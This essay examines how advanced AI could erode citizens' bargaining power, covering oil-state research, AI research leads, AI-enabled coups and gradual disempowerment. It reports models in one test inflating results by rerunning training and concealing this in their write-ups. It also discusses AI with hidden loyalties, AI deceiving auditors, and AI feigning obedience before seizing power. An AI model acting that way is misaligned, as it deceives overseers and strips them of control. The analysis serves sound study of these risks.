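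Governments that lose wage taxes might not collect AI revenue in their place. An oil field can't be moved abroad, but Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies already move intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. A country whose citizens use foreign AI could lose its wage taxes and get little in return. Its government would still need its people for revenue, but they would have very little left to tax. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose taxing AI use where the customer is.

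Oil states also vary widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. Oman's figures cast doubt on Irwin and colleagues' statement that most people in oil states such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

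Eibl and Hertog argue that Gulf rulers built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model well and implies that oil revenue alone did not determine how rulers behaved. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot most plots early and use cheap autonomous drones against the rest. They add that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later.

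### What the oil studies found

Michael Ross's classic statistical study, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), covered 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and controlled for factors such as income and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. Ross found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, including outside the Middle East. By his estimate, a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He also found some support for the idea that oil governments use low taxes and high spending to quieten demands for democracy, and that they build up their security forces.

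Countries with a lot of oil differ from other countries in many ways. A country with weak institutions, for example, may be undemocratic and also have few industries besides oil, which makes its dependence on oil look like the cause of its lack of democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to account for such differences by comparing each country with itself over time, using data on 168 countries going back to 1800. They used country and year fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between countries and shocks that hit all of them in the same year. They found no sign that countries became more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some of their results pointed towards a small benefit for democracy.

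Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data by period in *The Big Oil Change* (2012). They accept that there may have been no resource curse before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced one from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized control of the industry and kept the money. An average over two centuries therefore combines a long period when rulers received little of the revenue with a short one when they received most of it.

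Andersen and Ross's explanation is persuasive because it identifies a change in who received the money, and the AI analogy depends on the same thing. A government would resemble an oil state after 1980 if it owned the leading AI systems or taxed them heavily, but not if it let the profits go abroad. But the evidence is mostly about dictatorships that failed to become democracies. The fear about AI in rich countries is that democracies will decay, and oil may have done less harm to democracies.

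*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich dictatorships in Latin America were more likely to democratise than those without oil. One reason may be that oil money can pay for social programmes without heavy taxes on the rich, who then have less to fear from elections. The 5 per cent tax relies on the same idea, and AI revenue might have the same effect.

Every country in these studies, including those that lived almost entirely on oil revenue, still needed human soldiers, clerks and engineers. If that need restrained their rulers, the studies understate what would happen without it, and we can't use them to estimate by how much.

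### What Norway had before oil

Norway found large amounts of oil and remained one of the world's best-governed democracies. Its sovereign wealth fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who warns other countries not to expect the same result. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable civil service, working courts and a press that watched both.

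Norway alone is weak evidence, but Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti. It found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Together with Norway's example, this is the best evidence that established institutions can survive a large flow of money that doesn't depend on citizens.

Norway is still a weaker test than AI would be, because its government never had to keep serving people it could do without. Drago and Laine put the share of state revenue from sources other than oil at about 70 per cent, and much of that comes from people who work. Norwegians also staffed the ministries and the army throughout.

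### Votes without work

The most direct reply is that votes, courts and property rights don't depend on labour. Retired people don't work, yet governments in rich countries pay them pensions and politicians compete for their support. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, citizens have de jure power, which comes from political institutions, as well as de facto power, which comes from what they can do by force. They point out that when they wrote, Britain's Labour Party was making the country's key decisions because it had won an election, not through brute force.

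Pensioners are an imperfect example, though, because workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that stopped paying pensions would anger workers it needs. Nobody has seen how a government treats voters when hardly any of them work and it can replace the police who might side with them.

Laws also need someone to carry them out. If a president ignores a court, the judges rely on officials to refuse his orders, and the officials rely on the police and army not to arrest them for it. People rarely test this, because everyone expects everyone else to obey the law, and such expectations can be very stable. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that parties accept defeat when they have a reasonable chance of winning later. That reason would survive automation as long as the next election is real. Acemoglu and Robinson disagree with him about what keeps elites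 loyal. In their model, an elite that can't win elections may still get its way because the other side knows it could stage a coup.

Wealthy owners of AI also need their property rights enforced. Their shares in a data centre are worth something only if the people who control the weapons respect their ownership, so they have good reason to want independent courts and a government they can remove. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2015) presents a model in which ruling elites choose to hold and respect elections to share power among themselves, even though citizens pose no threat and there is no redistribution. If the model is right, elections could continue even after citizens lose the ability to rebel.

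But the paper is meant to explain countries where elections are bitterly contested while much of the population has no representation and the executive faces few constraints. Such elections decide which faction rules. They would not give most people agency in the sense used here, because voters could change the government but not much of what it does. The public would have to hope that some faction needed its votes badly enough to offer something in return.

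Institutions that already work well should therefore slow the loss of leverage, and in some countries they may prevent it. They offer less protection to the roughly six billion people who live in autocracies, where rulers could use AI without having to get past a court or an electorate. In democracies, much depends on what people do while governments still need them. During that time, citizens can bargain because they can strike or refuse orders, and officials can stop an illegal order by refusing to carry it out. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that citizens demand lasting institutions when they have power but expect to lose it, and anyone who takes full automation seriously is in that position now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up sharply.

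## How control of the most capable AI could fall to a few, and what spreads it

Citizens could lose their bargaining power without anyone gaining command over them. If thousands of firms owned equally good AI, strikes would give workers little leverage, but no owner could give orders to the rest. To decide the long-term future, a few people would also need much more capable AI than everyone else, or control of a powerful state.

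Control of the most capable AI could fall to a few if a developer or a country pulls ahead because its AI speeds up its own AI research, until nobody else can compete. It could also happen if a small group uses AI to seize a government. Both could happen together, since a large technical lead would make it easier to seize power, and a government could help a developer keep its lead.

### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

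Most technological leads fade because rivals copy the leader, but a lead in AI might last because AI could do the research that extends it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. If AI becomes as good at research as people are, the first developer to reach that point would gain the equivalent of an enormous research staff, which could then work on improving the AI itself.

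Faster progress also makes a given delay more serious. By the same paper's estimates, the computation used in leading training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms make that computation about three times as effective each year, and improvements after training add roughly another factor of three. Their combined effect is equivalent to multiplying computing power by over 30 each year. At 30-fold a year, a six-month lead is equivalent to having about 5.5 times as much computing power. If progress were twice as fast for everyone, the same lead would be equivalent to having 30 times as much.

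Whether the lead itself grows depends on how much it helps the leader and how fast rivals copy. Let D be the logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the rival's, so that D is zero when they are level. Suppose a lead speeds up the leader's research at a rate s, and copying closes the gap at a rate c, both in proportion to the size of the gap. Then

dD/dt = (s − c) × D

The lead widens if s is greater than c and shrinks if s is smaller. Suppose the leader starts out twice as capable as its rival and c is 1 per year. If s is 0.5, the leader is only about 17 per cent more capable after three years. If s is 1.5, it is 22 times as capable. These values are invented, but they show that a fairly small change in the feedback from AI research can decide whether the rival catches up.

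In reality, neither rate would stay fixed. Easy discoveries run out, which would lower s, and 80,000 Hours points out that an intelligence explosion might end quickly and let developers who are behind catch up.

Rivals copy a leading developer's work through published papers, departing employees, spies and the products themselves. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). OpenAI's announcement included a graph of how performance improved with the computation spent on each answer, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that drew on American training techniques and improved on them. When a developer sells access to its model,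 rivals can also train their own models on that model's answers.

Automation could close some of these channels. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would drop sharply once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know the secrets. If so, automated research would raise s and lower c at about the same time. But rivals could still learn from anything the leader sold, and a leader that sold nothing would need another way to pay for its chips.

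### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A lead in AI is not yet power over everyone else. Forethought asks whether a country could turn one into economic dominance without attacking anybody. At present, countries at similar growth rates keep their relative sizes. With AGI, a country could invest its output in more machine workers, which would produce more output to invest, so larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

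Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. Suppose a leading country produces 60 units and the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, produces 40. If k is 0.001, the leader starts out growing at 6 per cent a year and the bloc at 4 per cent.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
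| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output soon after year 16, so it can describe only part of the path. It also assumes that the two sides don't trade with or learn from each other.

The leader wins here because it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought thinks AGI might lift the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and by Forethought's estimate a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Eight times a quarter is more than the whole world, so the estimate is best read as an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3. Starting from the 14.6 per cent share that the IMF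 gives after adjusting for price differences between countries, the same calculation gives 58 per cent, only slightly more than half.

Cutting off trade would also be expensive. Making advanced chips takes equipment and skills from many countries, and a country that stopped trading would have to recreate them. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. If economies were doubling every year or faster, a government might accept that loss, or threaten a break to get better terms.

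Forethought finds copying the hardest objection to answer. AI needs factories, raw materials and human workers to make physical things, and most of these are outside the United States. If American AI directed workers in a German factory to build robots, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to ban some of American companies' most profitable sales, and the companies might lose those customers to Chinese competitors.

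Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It suggests that a small group might make that effort after a coup. It also suggests that the United States and its allies, which together already produce more than half of world output, might do so against authoritarian rivals by extending their limits on chip exports. The alliance would be very powerful, but it would not by itself leave decisions to a few people, because each member would still have its own government and voters.

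Allies might also hesitate to shut others out for fear of being shut out next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can shut out the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding promises might overcome this fear, and a single country could stop its own regions from breaking away.

A company would find it much harder. After gaining a monopoly on the best AI, it would need more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But if its capital took a year to double, which Forethought originally thought more realistic just after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion by then. Forethought now considers the faster case more plausible, because the company's AI might already have improved itself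 far beyond AGI. Forethought still thinks a company is unlikely to overtake the rest of the world, partly because a government would have strong security reasons to intervene while the company was building its industry.

### How fast the leaders are moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a rare inside view of the feedback from AI research. METR evaluates AI systems, and its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data.

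METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

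If AI has doubled the speed of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on how much computation goes into training and how well the algorithms use it. If computation grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the speed of overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments, and experiments take computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour speeds up, the required speed-up in algorithms is squared, so researchers need to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

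Karthik Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Making software progress 2.5 times as fast through labour alone would take about 5.3 times as much labour. If computing power rises along with labour, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. After accounting for the extra computing power, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

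How long a lead could last depends partly on whether AI research is limited by the chips needed for experiments. If clever AI were enough, the first developer to automate its research could pull ahead of competitors with far more chips. If experiments are a bottleneck, a rival with more chips can make up some of the difference. The outcome would then depend more on Nvidia, TSMC and the three companies that control most of the world's AI computing capacity. Control would still not be widely distributed, but governments can see and regulate chips more easily than ideas.

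AI was also still some way from inventing new methods without help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (David Owen and Lynette Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Fable's technique did not improve performance.

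Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they disclosed little or none of this in their write-ups. The transcripts show that the models recognised this would inflate the results. Newer models that had probably read the human paper did better but still fell short of it.

The two findings are consistent if AI can greatly speed up research that people direct and check but still struggles to run a whole project. A developer with such AI could gain a valuable lead but would still need its researchers. The Epoch AI result is a weak guide to what AI will be able to do even a year later. It comes from a single task and from models that had already been superseded when it was published, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast.

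Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. Anthropic therefore seems to have known useful things that its rivals did not, and to have expected those rivals to benefit quickly if they found out. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research, which people without METR's access would have had little chance of noticing.

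### How fast everyone else catches up

The price of a given level of AI has fallen faster than the tenfold a year that Altman estimated. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year on average, though the rate slowed from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. At the average rate, an organisation with a thousandth of a large company's budget could afford the same performance about two years and eight months later.

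But cheap access to AI doesn't give users control over it. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a hard science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. OpenAI owns both models, so it could still refuse a customer, change the model or raise the price. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that such price cuts are one reason open models threaten the leading companies less than many people think. Customers have less reason to switch to an open model if the leading companies' products keep getting cheaper.

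Open-weight models spread control because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. But they have to stay close to the frontier to check whoever leads it. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1, a delay that would correspond to about a threefold gap in effective computing power if progress runs at 30-fold a year. If progress were twice as fast, the same delay would mean a nearly tenfold gap. This is a single case from early 2025, and other open models may trail by more or less. Running millions of copies of a downloaded model also requires a data centre.

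Which leading company ranked first depended on the test. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had just come out ahead on a set of real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, where *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65 per cent for the two models. By November their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). These tests measure different things, so they don't show exactly how often the lead changed. But three companies could each claim a first place that autumn, which would be surprising if one of them were already far ahead.

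Faster AI progress doesn't have to help only one developer. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four general measures, driven by reasoning models. Several developers had adopted reasoning models within months of o1's release.

These comparisons all leave out unreleased models. Developers already use new models internally for months before the public gets them, so two companies that look evenly matched could be far apart. Even a close race would only partly protect most people's agency, because competition between three companies gives customers a choice and lets the companies check one another but doesn't give the public a say in what they build.

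### Seizing a state with AI

A small group could take over a powerful state without first outgrowing its rivals. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies. Established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three ways AI that surpasses top human experts could weaken this protection.

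**AI systems that replaced officials and soldiers could be built to obey one leader.** Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect this by default, since many people would insist that government AI follow the law, but they worry that the right behaviour is hard to specify. A president has legitimate authority over the army, so the designers of a military AI system would have to decide what it does when the president and a court disagree about what is legal. In a war scare, a government might deploy the system before anyone had settled that question.

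**AI could have hidden loyalties.** A model could appear to serve the institution that uses it while advancing somebody else's interests. Today's models can deceive only in basic ways that are easy to detect, and training them to deceive takes technical work that colleagues would probably notice. But deception by better models might be harder to detect, and AI might replace the colleagues who would notice the training. Executives of AI companies would have the best opportunity to create hidden loyalties, and outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

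**A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.** Companies are unlikely, for good reasons, to release AI that is superhuman at designing weapons or attacking computer systems. Fewer of a company's employees would need access once AI did the research, while a chief executive or a senior official could demand unrestricted access. Unlike the other two risks, this one doesn't require any army or ministry to have adopted AI.

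Each of these risks could make the others worse. Loyal AI staff would be less likely than human staff to expose an executive who wanted to build hidden loyalties into the next model. A model with hidden loyalties could also do poor work for everyone except the person it served. Forethought considers the danger much greater if a single project leads, but still serious if several do, because executives and officials could abuse their positions either way.

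### Would it work?

The scenario depends on AI far more capable than anything available in 2026. Hong reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Governments therefore have some time before a small group could replace a ministry or an army with machines, but the speed of progress at Anthropic is a reason not to count on much.

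Control of one government would also fall well short of control over the future. Forethought argues that rapid AI development might give the leading country dominance over all others. If so, a coup there would matter much more than a coup elsewhere. But to gain that dominance, the country would have to outgrow or overpower the rest, which would be difficult.

Almost everyone would have reason to resist a takeover, including most people who are powerful now, because they would lose out to whoever won. Courts, legislatures and rival companies with good AI of their own could be formidable opponents. But they would have to notice in time, and they might disagree about whom to fear. 80,000 Hours notes that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to take over but easier for officials to do so.

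Another objection is that the plotters could lose control to the AI they relied on. Those who fear this may hold back, but Forethought notes that others might wrongly trust their AI. An AI with its own goals could pretend to obey, help the group take power, and later seize it for itself.

The plotters' methods would make this mistake more likely. A leader who replaces human researchers has fewer people to spot a problem, and one who trains models to deceive auditors may find it hard to tell whether they are deceiving him too. The models in Owen and Bye's test knowingly inflated their results, and it took human reviewers to catch them. The models were not trying to seize power, and their behaviour may have been partly confusion, but someone planning a coup would need far more reliable reports than those models gave.

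The probability of any of this is hard to estimate. The history of mature democracies suggests that it is very low, but that history comes from a time when every coup needed many people to cooperate. 80,000 Hours calls the probability of extreme power concentration in general "high enough to be very concerning" but "far from guaranteed", which could mean anything from a few per cent to more than half.

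The risk that humans lose control of AI should lower our estimate of the chance that a few people end up in charge. It should lower our estimate of the chance that most people lose their agency by less, because if a coup succeeded and the AI then turned on the plotters, the public would still have no way to take back the government.

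## How people hand decisions to AI and its providers without being forced

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that steady improvements in AI could permanently end human influence over civilisation, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment needs no plotters, because it happens as firms and ministries automate one sensible step at a time.

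### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues think states, economies and cultures have served people fairly well because none of them could run without people. Cultures, for example, need people to write songs, teach children and pass on beliefs.

The least familiar point is about culture. A belief that made its followers unproductive used to weaken the group that held it, which limited how far it could spread. If machines did all the work, a belief could be very bad for people and still spread. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, praises this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though he disagrees with much of the argument.

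Competition then removes people from each system. An organisation that keeps people in jobs that AI does better falls behind its rivals and eventually loses its place to them. The three systems also affect one another. For example, voters might want the state to protect human jobs, but companies can spend their profits from automation on influencing laws and public opinion. If they succeed, they earn more and can spend more on influence the next time.

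Kulveit and colleagues don't think alignment would be enough to prevent this, because an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants will still replace people if the owner is under pressure to do so. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also knows of no good solution.

### A ministry that automates one step at a time

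Imagine a housing ministry that decides appeals when a council refuses building permission. It has a year's backlog, so it lets AI draft the rulings. Officials still read every file and correct the drafts, and the backlog disappears.

Builders also use AI, and an appeal that used to come with 50 pages of evidence now comes with 5,000. No official has time to read that much, so the ministry has AI evaluate the evidence and recommend a ruling. Three years later, auditors find that officials overturn only 2 per cent of the recommendations and are usually wrong when they do, so the minister makes the recommendations final.

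By then the change has spread well beyond the ministry. Builders no longer hire human planners to write evidence that only a machine will read, so students stop applying for planning courses. Residents who lose an appeal ask an AI assistant whether the ruling was fair, and it usually gives a sensible explanation of why it was. People come to see human rulings as slow and slightly reckless. A party that wanted to bring them back would need planners who no longer exist, face opposition from builders who profit from quick decisions, and have to persuade voters who see nothing wrong.

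Nobody in this example acted foolishly. The officials got homes built for waiting families, and the minister ended some bad rulings. But nobody asked the public whether machines should decide what gets built.

People might take the same steps even if they could foresee the result. Suppose each of 100 firms can save $5 million a year by automating its management. Each firm that automates also weakens people's control over the economy, which costs each of the 100 owners $100,000 a year. An owner who automates still gains $4.9 million from that decision. But if all 100 automate, each saves $5 million and loses $10 million. An owner who held out alone would do even worse, losing $9.9 million from the other firms' decisions and saving nothing. All of them would gain from an enforceable agreement not to automate, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they could make one.

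### Delegation that people can and can't take back

The minister could stop using AI drafts next week, because her officials still know how to write rulings. Stopping gets harder as those officials leave, so the change could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If a tenth of them leave each year and nobody replaces them, fewer than half remain after seven years and about an eighth after twenty.

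She could also lose the credibility to overrule the machine, even if she kept the legal right to do so. If its record were better than hers, a court or a newspaper would want to know why she had ignored it, so the safe choice for her would always be to agree with it.

Something similar can happen to one person with a chatbot. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI adviser that can only talk. The adviser gains real power as its user stops checking its answers, and those answers affect how fast that happens. The harm an answer can do grows as the user checks less, so a test before release might find that no single answer could do much harm, even though later answers could.

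### What people already hand over

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. They used AI to classify the conversations, which kept the text private, and checked that its ratings broadly matched human ratings. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

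Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would still have 76,000 such cases a day. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle involved a moderate or severe case of any kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users appeared to send romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them and return immediately for the next one. A few later expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

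Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its models on users' approval could encourage dependence without meaning to. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of user who leaves feedback may have changed.

The figures mostly count conversations in which something *could* go wrong. Clear signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Both are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking advice don't always go back and tell the chatbot. Delegation can also be harmless. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when a sailor who has GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars.

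Experiments can test whether people defer to AI when they would do better without it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong and let participants decline to answer any of them. In one of the five experiments, people declined 44 per cent of the questions without AI and 3 per cent with it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised the average confidence score from 30 to 76.

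Paying people ten cents for each right answer and charging them ten cents for each wrong one helped a little. People with AI then asked for its advice less often and got 17 per cent right, but people without AI got 33 per cent right under the same terms. These were trivia questions, and people might be more careful about a mortgage or a vote.

Shaw and Nave used logic puzzles on which the AI was sometimes wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that people who consulted it did 25 percentage points better than people without AI when it was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. At those rates, consulting the AI improves results on average if it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Good models would easily exceed that rate on most everyday questions, so any single act of deference is hard to object to. People can also learn to be more careful. According to PsyPost's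 *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds*, participants with an incentive to be accurate rejected 42 per cent of the faulty advice, up from 20 per cent.

### Do people lose the skills they stop using?

A few minutes of AI help can make people worse at the next task they do alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half the participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, while the control group solved 77 per cent.

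The loss was concentrated among the 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. People chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect who tends to ask for answers. Cheaper AI may make asking for answers more common. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available.

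*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a session of about 15 minutes can't show a lasting loss. It applies this criticism to the field in general, including an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers working with AI learned less about unfamiliar software.

The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, followed 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. But the patients differed between the two periods, and as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out,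 the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after they no longer had it. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

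| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before, once results were adjusted for differences between patients, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. AI also hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have depended on it. A tool that did most of the job would be a harder test. In the ministry, the main problem was that nobody trained new planners.

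### Could a provider steer its users?

AI can be very persuasive when people argue with it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

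People rarely use chatbots that way. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 people use a custom chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21 per cent of the votes and the stealth campaign about 1 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

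Four in ten people in the stealth group never saw the argument, because the subject didn't come up naturally. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it. A provider that secretly changed its chatbot's instructions before an election would therefore probably gain little and lose some customers. The risk would be greater if people began asking AI how to vote, or if unhappy users had no other chatbot to switch to.

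### From individuals to whole societies

None of these studies tests the main claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about how institutions behave under competition. Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection. People will probably have to compete with teams that combine people and AI before they have to compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win the work while their human members leave the value judgements to AI, the economy could drift away from what people want even while people still have jobs.

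AI can also make a group's decisions worse while making each member's judgment better. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question of fact, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time, because most errors cancel out. If they all follow the same AI, which is right 90 per cent of the time, each voter is much more likely to be right, but the majority's accuracy falls to 90 per cent. Real voters share many of their mistakes, so AI might still improve their decisions overall, although experiments that test people one at a time can't show whether it does.

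The claim about societies therefore rests mainly on the argument about competition. The experiments make it more plausible that people will readily accept AI advice and often stop checking it, but the evidence that they then lose the ability to manage without AI is much weaker. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A war or a long shortage of chips could give institutions time to adapt, or force them to keep their staff.

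### Why handing over decisions might be good

Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to AI that is truly aligned. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and better advice could give them more control over what happens. In the housing ministry, AI could give every resident an advocate as good as the builders', which no ministry could afford with human lawyers.

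AI could also help people make decisions together. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It collects a group's written opinions, drafts a statement that all the members might accept, and revises it after they criticise it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. A ministry could consult a hundred thousand residents in this way. That would increase the residents' agency only if the ministry had to act on what they said. They would also need a way to check that the mediator had reported their views fairly.

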